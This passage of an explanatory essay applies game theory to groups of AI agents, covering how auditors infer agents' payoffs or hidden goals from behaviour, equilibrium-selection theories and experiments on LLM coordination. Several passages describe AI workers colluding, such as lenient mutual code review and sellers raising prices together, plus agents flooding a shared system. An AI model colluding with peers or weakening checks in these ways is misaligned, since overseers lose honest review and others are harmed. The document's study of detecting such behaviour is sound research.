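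Factors that affect only one player's payoff narrow the set further. If some factor makes one firm certain to stay out, the other firm no longer has to guess what its competitor will do, so its choice directly reveals its own payoffs. An organization could do the same by barring one worker from a random sample of jobs and observing which of those jobs the other worker claims.

### How a wrong selection rule biases the estimates

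Suppose the workers in the original task-claiming game divide half the jobs by custom and randomize on the other half. Clashes then occur on 2/9 of jobs, or 22 percent. The auditor knows that claiming a job alone pays 2 but does not know the cost of a clash, *c*, and assumes the workers always randomize. If each worker claims a job with probability *q*, randomizing is an equilibrium only if 2(1 − *q*) = *cq*, which gives *q* = 2/(2 + *c*). A clash rate of 22 percent implies a *q* of about 0.47, so the auditor estimates *c* at 2.24, more than twice its true value of 1. The estimate is too high because the auditor attributes the low clash rate entirely to the workers' dislike of clashing, when it was partly due to their custom.

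If the auditor leaves the selection rule free, the clash rate shows only that *c* is at most 2.24. That range is less precise, but it includes the true value. The auditor can narrow it to a single value by also counting unclaimed jobs. The ratio of clashes to unclaimed jobs is (2/*c*)², whatever share of jobs the workers settle by custom. The observed ratio is 4, so *c* is 1. This works only if the workers have no partly private signals and the organization keeps a record of jobs that nobody took. Still, it illustrates Tamer's general point that a model with several equilibria can contain enough information to identify the payoffs.

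Molinari warns that the choice of rule can substantially affect the estimates, and that theory and data may give no reason to prefer one rule over another. An auditor looking for hidden goals could be misled by assuming the wrong rule. If A usually takes the contested jobs, but the auditor assumes a rule that splits them evenly between the workers, A will seem to want them more than B does.

### When several theories fit the same data

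The assumption of equilibrium can also be wrong. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, call such assumptions solution concepts and show that two of them can imply exactly the same frequencies. In their example, two firms have random costs of entering a market, and a firm earns revenue *η* only if it enters alone. Under one solution concept, the firms play an equilibrium without randomizing, and the more profitable firm enters if either could. Under the other, the firms avoid risk, so both stay out whenever either could enter alone.

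If costs follow independent standard normal distributions and *η* is 0.84, the cautious firms leave 13 percent of markets unserved. A researcher who wrongly assumes equilibrium can still match every frequency in the data by setting *η* to about 0.36, which understates the effect of competition by more than half.

The two theories also predict different policy effects. Suppose the government subsidizes the first firm for entering markets that the second doesn't enter. The subsidy reduces the number of markets without service if the firms play an equilibrium, but increases it if they are cautious and *η* is 0.84. In some markets, the second firm used to enter because it knew the first would stay out. With the subsidy, the first might enter, so the second is no longer sure of being alone, and neither enters.

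More varied payoffs can distinguish theories that make the same predictions in one game. The table compares four such theories in the task-claiming game and in a variant where two workers that claim the same job each gain half a point instead of losing a point.

| How the workers choose | A clash costs each worker 1 | A clash pays each worker 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without randomizing | Exactly one claims | Both claim |
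| Any rationalizable action | Anything can happen | Both claim |
| Best worst-case payoff | Nobody claims | Both claim |
| Highest joint payoff | Exactly one claims | Exactly one claims |

If workers lose points when they claim the same job, workers that collude to maximize their combined score look the same as workers that each pursue their own score. The two behave differently if workers still gain a few points from claiming the same job, because each worker then does best for itself by claiming, but colluding workers still leave the job to one of them.

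Kashaev and Salcedo give conditions under which an observer can tell all four kinds of behavior apart. Each player must have its own observable factor that makes its payoff vary widely and affects behavior only through the payoffs. They also assume that the unobserved influences on payoffs are normally distributed, though they show how to relax this assumption.

The requirement that the factors affect behavior only through payoffs matters even if the observer knows every payoff. Without it, the observer can't establish from data that players are in equilibrium unless every rationalizable outcome is also an equilibrium outcome. For example, two workers might clash on 4/9 of jobs because each expects the other to stay out, and leave 1/9 unclaimed because each expects the other to step in. Workers randomizing in equilibrium would produce the same frequencies, but here the workers' expectations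 are often wrong. An organization that writes the scoring rule may still face this problem. If it announces a higher bonus in a reworded prompt, the new wording may itself change what a language model does.

### Which payoffs fit an observed equilibrium

An auditor who doesn't know what the workers value can ask which payoffs would make the observed behavior an equilibrium. If the selection rule is unrestricted, there is always at least one answer. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) points out that any behavior is consistent with a game in which each player's payoff is the same for every outcome, because nobody can gain by switching.

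Repeating the same observation does little to narrow the possibilities. Suppose the auditor sees two workers approve each other's code leniently a thousand times. This implies that a worker with a lenient peer does at least as well by being lenient as by being strict. It doesn't show which choice would be better for a worker with a strict peer, so the auditor can't tell whether mutual strictness is also an equilibrium.

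Varied observations help more, especially when combined with some information about payoffs. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* considers an observer who sees, for each equilibrium, how often each combination of actions occurs and each player's average payoff. If the game has two players with two actions each, and the payoffs change little between observations, the observer can approximately recover the payoffs from four sufficiently different equilibria. If the four are nearly identical, very different payoffs can fit them equally well.

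Some behavior fits no fixed payoffs if the auditor assumes that each observed choice was strictly better for the worker than the alternatives. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) make this assumption in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*. Suppose workers A and B can each check strictly or leniently, and both are lenient. The organization then removes B's option to be strict, and A switches to strict checking. B is still lenient and A has the same options as before, so no fixed payoffs can make both of A's choices strictly best.

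### Observations that would refute incentive-only behavior

The following observations would let an auditor who knows the payoffs rule out incentive-only behavior under every selection rule, if they recur too often to be chance. The auditor would need further evidence to tell whether the behavior comes from a goal of the workers' own, a disposition or a mistake.

- **A worker takes a dominated action when nobody can reward it later.** An example is holding back in the last round of the pace game, when both workers know it is the last.
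- **A worker relies on a peer to act against the peer's own score.** In the review game where A gets 3.5 for being strict alone, B would do this by staying lenient, provided it understands A's payoffs.
- **Outcomes occur with frequencies that no equilibrium allows.** In the task-claiming game, exactly one worker might claim fewer than 4/9 of the jobs. Workers that are still learning what their peers do can also produce such figures, so the auditor should look at later records.
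- **A worker earns less in the long run than it could secure alone.** In the pace game, this means an average below 1 point per round, with no prospect of making up the loss later.
- **Workers show restraint that no threat could sustain.** Two workers in the pace game might hold back in every round although reassignment and memory loss keep *δ* below 1/2.

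## Theories of which equilibrium is played

In the review game, mutual strictness and mutual leniency are both equilibria, so an auditor can't tell from the payoffs alone which one to expect. Game theorists have proposed theories of equilibrium selection, which predict which equilibrium players will reach. Several of these theories predict leniency, for different reasons.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

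John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium, and at least one player more. In the review game, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is mutual strictness, which gives each worker a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance depends on what the players lose by deviating. A worker that deviates from mutual strictness loses 1 point, while one that deviates from mutual leniency loses 3. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for strictness and 3 × 3 = 9 for leniency, so mutual leniency is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is also the better choice for a player who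 thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. A worker with that belief does better by being lenient in the review game.

A lecture on global games from MIT OpenCourseWare defines a finer measure, *p*-dominance. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player gives at least probability *p* to the others playing their equilibrium actions. Mutual strictness is 3/4-dominant and mutual leniency is 1/4-dominant, so strictness requires three times as much confidence that the peer will do the same.

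The two criteria therefore conflict. Harsanyi and Selten originally treated the payoff-dominant equilibrium as the rational choice in such games, but Harsanyi adopted risk dominance in 1995. An organization could remove the conflict by raising the quality bonus above 6 points. Mutual leniency would still be an equilibrium, but a worker with no idea what its peer will do would prefer to be strict. If mutual leniency were worth 5 points, as in the collusive-looking version of the game, leniency would meet both criteria.

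Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the task-claiming game, because one equilibrium favors A, the other favors B, and the product of the losses is 2 in both. A theory that treats identical players identically, such as Harsanyi and Selten's, leaves only the equilibrium in which both workers randomize. Each worker's expected score is then 0 points, although they could average 1 point each by taking turns.

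### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason for a worker to treat its peer's choice as a coin toss that doesn't assume ignorance about the peer from the start. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. For games with two players and two actions, Carlsson and van Damme proved that as the error shrinks, repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

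Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through an example that applies to the review game. Suppose lenient checking has a payoff of *x* instead of 3, and *x* varies from release to release. Strict checking still has a payoff of 4 if the peer is strict and 0 otherwise. If both workers knew *x* exactly, strictness would be dominant for *x* below 0 and leniency for *x* above 4. Between those values, there would be two equilibria in which neither worker randomizes.

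Now suppose each worker has only its own estimate of *x*, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A worker whose estimate is above 4 is lenient whatever it expects its peer to do. A worker whose estimate is 3.9 sees a 24 percent chance that its peer's estimate is above 4, in which case the peer will be lenient. Strictness is therefore worth at most 4 × 0.76, or about 3.0, so this worker should be lenient too. The same calculation rules out strictness for every estimate above about 3.78.

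If the peer also reasons this way, it will be lenient whenever its own estimate is above 3.78. Strictness is then a bad choice for estimates slightly below 3.78 too, so the limit falls to 3.60, then to 3.44, and so on. Similar reasoning raises a lower limit that starts at 0, since a worker with an estimate below 0 is always strict. The two limits meet at 2. A worker whose estimate is exactly 2 thinks the peer's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so strictness has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/2 = 2, the same as leniency.

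Workers are thus strict only if their estimate of *x* is below 2. At *x* = 3, with small errors, both are lenient, even though they would do better if both were strict. Making the errors smaller only increases the number of steps needed to reach the cutoff, which stays the same.

Morris and Shin offer a shortcut for predicting the outcome, though they don't claim that real players go through this reasoning. The shortcut assumes that each player thinks every possible share of the others choosing a given action is equally likely. Suppose a release passes only if all five members of a team are strict. A worker using this rule thinks that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its peers are equally likely to be strict, so it gives only a 1/5 chance to all four being strict. Strictness is then worth 0.8, so the cutoff falls from 2 to 0.8. Larger teams should therefore be more prone to leniency.

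*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (2020) cites laboratory studies as strong support for this approach. But the theory is less definite in larger games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extended the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions when the actions are complements, but found that the selected outcome may depend on the form of the errors.

AI workers may also lack the uncertainty that the theory requires. Morris and Shin argue that multiple equilibria often result from the simplifying assumptions that payoffs are common knowledge and that players are certain how others will behave in equilibrium. Payoffs are nearly common knowledge between two workers whose prompts contain the same scoring rule, if each knows that the other's prompt contains it. The workers may still make private errors if they have to estimate, for example, how long their other tasks will take.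 According to *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, a unique outcome requires only that players cannot perfectly distinguish nearly identical situations. A program can easily distinguish a payoff of 1.99 from one of 2.01, but experiments are needed to establish whether a language model's choices change sharply between the two.

Morris and Shin also explain that public information can have more influence than private information of the same quality because someone who hears an announcement learns that everybody else has heard it too. An instruction in a prompt that all workers share could have this effect, even if it only repeats what each of them already knew.

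### Rare mistakes in a large group

Another group of theories assumes much less reasoning. Foster and Young (1990), *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study populations whose members adjust to one another and occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a noticeable share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

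Suppose 20 AI workers each play the review game with all the others in every round. Each worker usually chooses the best response to what its peers did in the previous round, but with a small probability it does the opposite. Being strict is the best response only if at least 3/4 of a worker's 19 peers, which means at least 15, were strict.

If everyone is strict and four workers mistakenly act leniently, everyone becomes strict again, because each strict worker still has 15 strict peers. Five mistakes leave the strict workers with only 14 strict peers each, and within two rounds everyone is lenient. Starting from mutual leniency, it takes 16 simultaneous mistakes to make everyone strict. In a large population, the shares of workers who must make mistakes to cause these two shifts approach 1/4 and 3/4. Since many simultaneous mistakes are much less likely than a few, the population spends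 nearly all its time in mutual leniency.

That result describes the very long run. If each worker errs independently 1 percent of the time, five or more err in the same round only about once in 730,000 rounds, so an organization that starts with strict reviewers might never see the collapse. If workers err 10 percent of the time, five or more err in the same round about 4 percent of the time, and mutual strictness should last only about 23 rounds on average.

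The result also depends on mistakes being equally likely everywhere. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show that if mistake rates can vary with the state of the population, suitable small rates can produce nearly any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. With equal mistake rates, the population settles on the second action. Bergin and Lipman point out that people who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. Suppose the mistake rate is *ε* when most of the population chooses the second action, but *ε* raised to the power *α* near the equilibrium where everyone chooses the first. In a large population,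 if *α* is above 3/2, the population settles on the first action instead.

In the review game, *α* would have to be above 3, because leaving mutual leniency takes about three times as many mistakes as leaving mutual strictness. If lenient workers err 1 percent of the time, workers in a mostly strict population would have to err less than once in a million choices. They might well err more often than lenient workers, because careful checking is more complex than approving everything, and Bergin and Lipman suggest that computational errors are more common in complex situations.

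Which equilibrium is played also depends on how workers learn. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, found that players can reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium if they imitate success instead of calculating a best response. Suppose workers play in random pairs and then all copy whoever scored highest. If two workers in a lenient population play strict by mistake and happen to be paired, each gets 4, the highest score available, so everyone becomes strict. This could happen in an organization that regularly gives all its workers the top scorer's prompt.

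### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked people to name a year or an English city. People who only had to give an answer often named their birth year or hometown. Of those paid for matching an unknown partner's answer, most named 1990, then the current year, and London. Matching on any other year or city would have paid the same, so payoffs cannot explain which answers they chose.

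In the review game, the name of an action could decide the outcome. Two workers might both be strict if the options were "standard review" and "quick approval", and both lenient if they were "extended audit" and "standard approval". Either choice would be a best response if each worker expected the other to choose the option labeled "standard". In the task-claiming game, a salient custom might be that the worker listed first takes the job.

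This theory gives a prediction only if the observer knows what stands out to the players. An experimenter can measure this by paying people, or scoring models, solely on whether their choices match. Without that measurement, an observer could explain any outcome afterwards by finding something about it that stands out.

### The pace game

Payoff dominance doesn't select a single equilibrium in the pace game, because many different threats can sustain holding back in every round. If the choice is only between holding back in every round and racing in every round, holding back is payoff-dominant whenever it is an equilibrium, that is, when *δ* is at least 1/2.

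Risk dominance is also hard to apply to all the strategies of a repeated game, since many of them produce the same behavior. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, follow Blonski and Spagnolo in comparing only two strategies. In the pace game, one is the trigger strategy, under which a worker holds back until someone races and then races forever. The other is to race in every round. The table gives worker A's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted.

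| Worker A's strategy | Worker B uses the trigger strategy | Worker B always races |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategy | 3 | *δ* |
| Always race | 5 − 4*δ* | 1 |

If A thinks the two strategies equally likely for B, the trigger strategy is at least as good when

3 + *δ* ≥ (5 − 4*δ*) + 1, that is, *δ* ≥ 3/5.

For *δ* between 1/2 and 3/5, the workers could sustain restraint, but a worker unsure of its peer does better to race. For restraint to be worthwhile, A must believe that its peer is playing the trigger strategy with a probability of at least (1 − *δ*)/(3*δ* − 1). This threshold is 100 percent when *δ* is 1/2, 50 percent when it is 3/5, and about 14 percent when it is 0.8. Keeping the same workers together for longer therefore reduces the trust they need.

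The payoff to a worker that holds back while its peer races affects risk dominance. It does not affect the threshold of 1/2, because no worker receives it while both follow the trigger strategy. If that payoff fell from 0 to −2, restraint would still be possible at a *δ* of 1/2 but would become risk-dominant only at about 0.71. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite experiments by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo in which changing this payoff affected how often people cooperated.

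Whether risk dominance explains cooperation can also depend on which cooperative strategy researchers use in the analysis. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which players' intended actions sometimes went wrong. Risk dominance had not explained cooperation when researchers used tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, but it did when Bigoni and colleagues used a similar strategy that can be part of an equilibrium. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a different threshold for players who can talk first and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

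Stochastic stability can predict a much bleaker outcome. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a result by Volij (2002) that when players use simple programs as strategies, always defecting is the only stochastically stable strategy. In the pace game, that would mean constant racing, however patient the workers are.

### What people do in experiments

The minimum-effort experiments of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil are a severe test of payoff dominance. Participants played the same game as the five-worker team described earlier, with payoffs in the same proportions. The lowest choice in the group limited everyone's gains, and everyone did best if all chose 7. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there, and by the tenth round 72 percent of participants chose 1. When participants played in pairs and kept the same partner, most pairs reached 7.

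Risk dominance accounts for much of this difference. With the five-worker team's payoffs, choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 6 points if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 6 if anyone chooses 1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least 50 percent. In a group of 15, someone who thinks each of the others has an independent 95 percent chance of choosing 7 would put the chance that they all do at 49 percent. In a pair, a participant needs to be just 50 percent sure that one other person will choose 7.

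Dal Bó and Fréchette studied repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in 18 sessions with 266 students at New York University. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the same two people would play again. When a repeated game ended, participants got new partners, and each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The researchers used six treatments, varying the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round, which corresponds to *δ*. The table shows what theory implies for cooperation in each treatment.

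| Chance of another round | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium, but not risk-dominant | Equilibrium and risk-dominant |
| 3/4 | Equilibrium, but not risk-dominant | Equilibrium and risk-dominant | Equilibrium and risk-dominant |

Cooperation declined to low levels as people gained experience in treatments where it was not an equilibrium, but it didn't necessarily increase in treatments where it was. When cooperation was also risk-dominant, it increased on average, but in several sessions it declined and ended far from full cooperation. People reached high levels of cooperation only when the reward and the chance of another round were high enough. Risk dominance is therefore a better guide than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee high cooperation. The results also contradict theories, such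 as the one based on simple programs, in which even very patient players always end up defecting.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 papers. Dal Bó and Fréchette co-wrote the papers that supplied about two thirds of these choices, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data. They find that experience is important. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first repeated game people play, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth.

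Their estimates for the fifteenth game, applied to the pace game's payoffs, imply that about 43 percent of people would hold back in the first round at a *δ* of 1/2, 51 percent at 3/5 and 68 percent at 0.8. The statistical model assumes a smooth relationship, so it could not show a sudden jump at 3/5. Still, the estimates suggest that people near the threshold would be divided, while the theory predicts that they would all make the same choice.

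Goeree and Louis (2017), in *M Equilibrium*, question the assumption that players have correct beliefs about one another. In their experiments, beliefs differed from person to person and did not match what others did. They propose a theory that requires only that players choose better options more often than worse ones, and that their beliefs rank the options in the same order as the others' actual behavior does.

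In the review game, the theory allows either both workers to be strict more than 3/4 of the time or both to be strict less than half of the time. A pair that is strict in 60 percent of reviews fits neither range, because lenient checking is better against such a peer, so each worker should choose it more than half of the time. The theory allows for mistakes and wrong beliefs, but it doesn't predict which range will occur.

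### Agents from different developers

People in these experiments could learn from many rounds of play, but agents trained by different companies may meet for the first time when a lot is at stake. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game and identifies two problems.

The first is the equilibrium selection problem. Two developers may each train a population of agents until it settles on an equilibrium that seems fair, but the two equilibria may differ. Suppose one developer's agents learn to take turns claiming jobs, while the other's learn that the less busy agent should claim. When agents from the two populations meet, they may both claim the same job or both leave it, much like drivers following the two conventions described earlier. If each agent also punishes breaches of its own rule,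 the conflict can continue even though conflict is not a goal of either agent.

The second is the prior selection problem. A prior is the probability an agent gives to something before it sees the relevant evidence. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that all players start from the same prior, but agents trained separately may start from different ones. In Clifton's example, one agent demands resources and threatens serious harm, and the other doesn't know whether the first has committed to carrying out the threat.

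Suppose the target loses 2 points if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It then gives in only if it thinks the chance that the threatener is really committed is above 20 percent. If the target's estimate is 10 percent, but the threatener believes the target's estimate is 30 percent, a committed threatener will make the threat and expect it to work. The target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both get their worst outcome. If they had started from the same estimate and both had known it, a committed threatener would have made the threat only if it was going to work.

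Developers could avoid both problems by building a single agent together, or by jointly choosing how their agents will behave. Clifton doubts they will always agree on that much, so he also suggests narrower agreements that cover only high-stakes encounters. These could specify a bargaining procedure and a way to derive a common estimate from evidence both agents can see. He concludes that testing an agent's safety in isolation is not enough, because it may behave safely with some partners but not others.

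### Which assumptions fit copies of one model

Every theory that picks a single equilibrium in the review game does so by adding an assumption about the players, for example about what they believe, how they learn or what stands out to them. The theorists mostly had separate individuals in mind, and some of their assumptions fit better than others when an organization runs many copies of one model.

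Equal odds poorly describe what a copy could know about its peer. Suppose the workers have records showing that their model checks strictly in 80 percent of cases under the current prompt. The best response is then to be strict, which makes strictness even more common. If the figure is 70 percent, the best response is to be lenient, and strictness disappears. The copies reach the strict equilibrium if their initial rate of strict checking is above 75 percent and the lenient one if it is below, so the outcome depends on a disposition they had before they started adjusting to one another.

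A copy might instead assume that its peer will make the same choice it does. It would then compare 4 points for mutual strictness with 3 for mutual leniency, and be strict. But the same reasoning would make it hold back in a single round of the pace game, even though racing is dominant there. Copies that reason this way would not choose best responses in the usual sense, so the theories in this section would not describe them.

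The assumption that workers make mistakes independently is unrealistic for copies. A confusing change to a shared prompt, or an update to the model, can make all 20 workers err in the same round. Suppose such an event happens once in 10,000 rounds and reverses everyone's choice, while each worker errs on its own 1 percent of the time. The shared error is then far more common than five workers erring together by chance. In any given round, the population would be about as likely to leave strictness as to leave leniency, so it would spend roughly half its time in each.

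Shared salience may fit copies well, because the same training gives them the same associations with words like "standard" and "approve". These associations should help them choose the same action in the review game. In the task-claiming game they need to choose different actions, so a shared habit helps only if something distinguishes them, such as a name or number.

These assumptions imply different selection probabilities, the chances that a given equilibrium is played. The chance of mutual leniency is close to 100 percent if workers consider a strict and a lenient peer equally likely, close to 0 if every worker copies the top scorer, and about 50 percent with shared shocks. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, so to tell which case applies, an auditor would have to measure how the particular model behaves with its own copies.

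## How groups of language-model agents settle on one outcome

Researchers have started testing which equilibrium language models reach in games that have several. Most of these experiments involve two agents that choose once or a few times, and a few involve hundreds of agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents formed a group even though their developer had meant them to work alone.

### Agreement without communication

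Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can find focal points, the options that stand out to everyone. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on which of three sets of instructions they received, respondents simply gave an answer, guessed what someone else would answer, or tried to match an unknown partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

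To measure agreement, the researchers take the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer and multiply it by the number of options. Random answers score about 1. If seven of ten respondents choose one of four options and the other three choose another, 24 of the 45 pairs match, and the score is 4 × 24/45, or about 2.1.

When asked only for an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Their advantage shrank when they were asked to guess or to match. They still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits that appear whether or not they are trying to agree, while people tend to change their answers once they have a reason to match.

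The models' habits can also hurt coordination. On the Nottingham questions, they favored central options while people relied on other cues. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then fell back on a rule such as taking the first option, although the order was random. Two workers who follow that rule will choose differently if their lists start with different options. Agreement rose when all the models came from one family, and also when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. The outcome in these games depends on what is salient, which for a model depends largely on its training. The main results come from older open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so they are weak evidence of how well the newest models do.

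Salience can also settle games in which players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they both named gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Every complete agreement is an equilibrium, so ten disks allow 1,024 equilibria. Against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. A prompt that made it greedier reduced its average payoff from 28.5 to 27.3.

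### Playing against a copy

Agents in one organization often run on the same model, and they may know it. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its counterparts were running the same model and asked it to maximize its own reward. The copies chose once, without messages or memory, and the researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination.

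The score is +1 if the copies reached the best joint outcome, 0 if their combined result matched the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike, and −1 if they reached the worst joint outcome. In the review game, two strict copies would score +1 and two lenient ones 0. In the task-claiming game, the copies would score +1 if exactly one claimed the job and −1 if both did.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly every two-player game, and Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types. The other 11 models were open-weight, with at most 14 billion parameters, and their results depended heavily on the type of game. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, which has the structure of the review game, but below −0.5 in games where the two players had to choose different actions. Most of the small models scored near zero in chicken,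 where the players need different roles but both prefer the same one, as in the task-claiming game, though Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76.

If two copies of a model get identical prompts and each independently chooses the first of two actions with probability *p*, their choices differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/2. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different choices, so its copies probably used some difference between their prompts, such as which of them was Player 1.

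GPT-5.6 Luna's results in the Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to reconcile with incentives. It scored roughly halfway between mutual defection and the best outcome. In the pace game, two copies would score 0.5 if each held back about 38 percent of the time, even though racing is the dominant choice in a single round. A copy might hold back because it assumes its peer will make the same choice or because it is generally disposed to cooperate, and the score is consistent with either explanation.

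Teams were less successful, although the researchers tested only the small models in team games, leaving out the two strongest because of the cost. In games between two teams of two or three agents, with two actions each, eight of the 11 models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in three of the six types of game. With three actions, nearly all of them did worse in nearly every type. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent with one partner has to predict only one other choice, while an agent in a team has to consider many ways its teammates might divide.

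### Differences between developers and generations

The most direct evidence on the pace game comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models and 38 games. One of the games is a Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly the pace game's payoffs. It lasts ten rounds, and the prompt includes this number, so players who care only about points and know this about each other should defect in every round.

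Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They were easier to predict from a model's developer than from its size, reasoning ability or generation. In games where players only needed to coordinate, the models differed much less, with success rates between 62 and 85 percent.

Three models showed different patterns of cooperation across rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57 percent of the time in the last, when nobody could reward it later. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87 percent and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth round, but never cooperated in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

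Gemini's pattern is compatible with incentives if its opponents might cooperate to the end, because a player can then gain by cooperating for most of the game and defecting at the end, as in the explanation that Fudenberg and Maskin discuss. Some opponents in this population did cooperate to the end. Claude gives up points by cooperating in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may simply not be inclined to reason backward from the end, a disposition that doesn't require valuing cooperation.

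A new version of a model can change the outcome even if the organization keeps its scoring rule. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. Part of OpenAI's decline may reflect size, because the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. All these models have successors, so the figures mainly show how much selection probabilities can change.

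### Why copies do not choose independently

The theories of rare mistakes and randomized equilibria assume that each player's choice varies independently of the others'. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents' choices were far from independent. When agents running on one model came online together to build a game, 18 of 30 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random would have chosen the same name at least 35 percent of the time, although the possible names were practically unlimited. In another experiment, agents with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly gave their first short story the same title.

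Anthropic attributes this to the similarity between copies. They have the same trained model, and if their instructions and circumstances are also the same, they tend to do the same thing. Their shared training then determines which outcome the whole group settles on.

Correlated choices can help when workers need to match. Suppose 15 copies of a model play the minimum-effort game, and each has a 95 percent chance of choosing the highest level of care. All 15 choose it 46 percent of the time if they choose independently, but 95 percent of the time if they always choose alike.

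In the task-claiming game, the same similarity lowers both workers' scores. If two workers each claim a job with probability 2/3 but always make the same choice, both claim it in two thirds of cases and neither does in the remaining third. Each then averages −2/3 of a point, instead of the 0 they would get by choosing independently. An auditor would find no cases in which exactly one worker claims the job, a pattern that no equilibrium allows. But the workers may have no private motive and may only have failed to take into account that their peer reasons as they do.

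Anthropic saw a comparable failure in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similarly, a worker in the pace game gains nothing from planning to race first if its peer plans to start in the same round. Anthropic doesn't report how many groups it tested or how the agents chose when to defect, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

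Agents that managed job queues on a limited-capacity system had the same problem on a larger scale. Without another way to coordinate, they all began checking the queue up to 30 times per second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Sending more requests may have been sensible for one agent if the others did not, but together they flooded the system. Anthropic found in a separate pricing experiment that similarity between sellers can also help them raise prices together.

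What all the agents know can also affect which outcome a group settles on. Anthropic gave groups of four a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the worse option, while the decisive facts were spread among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of cases, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. The groups tended to settle on the option favored by the facts everyone already knew, even though their members together had better information.

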